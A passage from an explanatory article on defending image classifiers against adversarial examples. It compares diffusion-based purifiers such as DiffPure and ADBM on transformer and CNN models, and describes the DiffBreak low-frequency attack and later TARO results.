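| DeiT-S | DiffPure | 73.6% | 43.2% | Adjoint method |
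| XCiT-S | DiffPure | 76.6% | 55.6% | No |
| XCiT-S | CGDMP | 76.6% | 55.5% | No |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | DiffPure | 67.8% | 40.9% | Adjoint method |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (CNN) | DiffPure | 71.2% | 44.4% | Adjoint method |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | DiffPure | 70.4% | 42.6% | No |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | CGDMP | 70.4% | 41.7% | No |

XCiT-S has a large lead over ResNet-50, but DeiT-S falls between the two CNNs in its test, so the results don't show a general advantage for transformers. DiffPure's 43.2% on DeiT-S was 7.7 points above the best result from adversarial training of the same model at the time. But the adjoint method overstated robustness by about 25 points on CIFAR-10, so the true figure for DeiT-S is probably lower. Larger adversarially trained ViTs have since reached about 50–56% at this budget, without a purifier's extra running time.

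Li, Sun and colleagues also put an ADBM trained with a CNN in front of a ViT. This gave robust accuracy comparable to that of an ADBM trained with the ViT itself. A developer may therefore be able to reuse one purifier for several classifiers, even if their architectures differ.

### DiffBreak and low-frequency attacks

The newest attacks use changes that the noise added during purification doesn't hide. DiffBreak (Kassis and colleagues, 2025) makes smooth, low-frequency changes to an image. It uses a learned measure of visual similarity to guide the size of the changes, so they don't have to stay within a bound on a norm such as ℓ∞.

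A smooth change to an image can survive noise that would hide a speckled one. With α = 0.9, the noise in a single color value was about five times as large as the attack. If the attack raises 100 neighboring values by the same amount, the noise in their average is a tenth as large, about 0.03, while the attack is still 0.06. The diffusion model may then treat the change as part of the picture. Nie and colleagues had already noted that DiffPure can't remove color-related corruptions, which are often smooth as well.

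*TARO* (2026) tested DiffBreak on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet and averaged the results over 20 random runs. A version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both had 0.0% robust accuracy. For attacks within the 8/255 budget, the best-supported range is still the 42% to 48% robust accuracy that Li, Sun and colleagues measured for DiffPure and ADBM.

*TARO* reports that its own purifier and an earlier method, AAOpt, both kept substantially more accuracy under DiffBreak. Its purifier also withstood adversarial images made for DiffPure. The purifier's designers ran these tests themselves, as DiffPure's designers did when they reported 71% in 2022, and no independent group has yet published a stronger attack on TARO's purifier.
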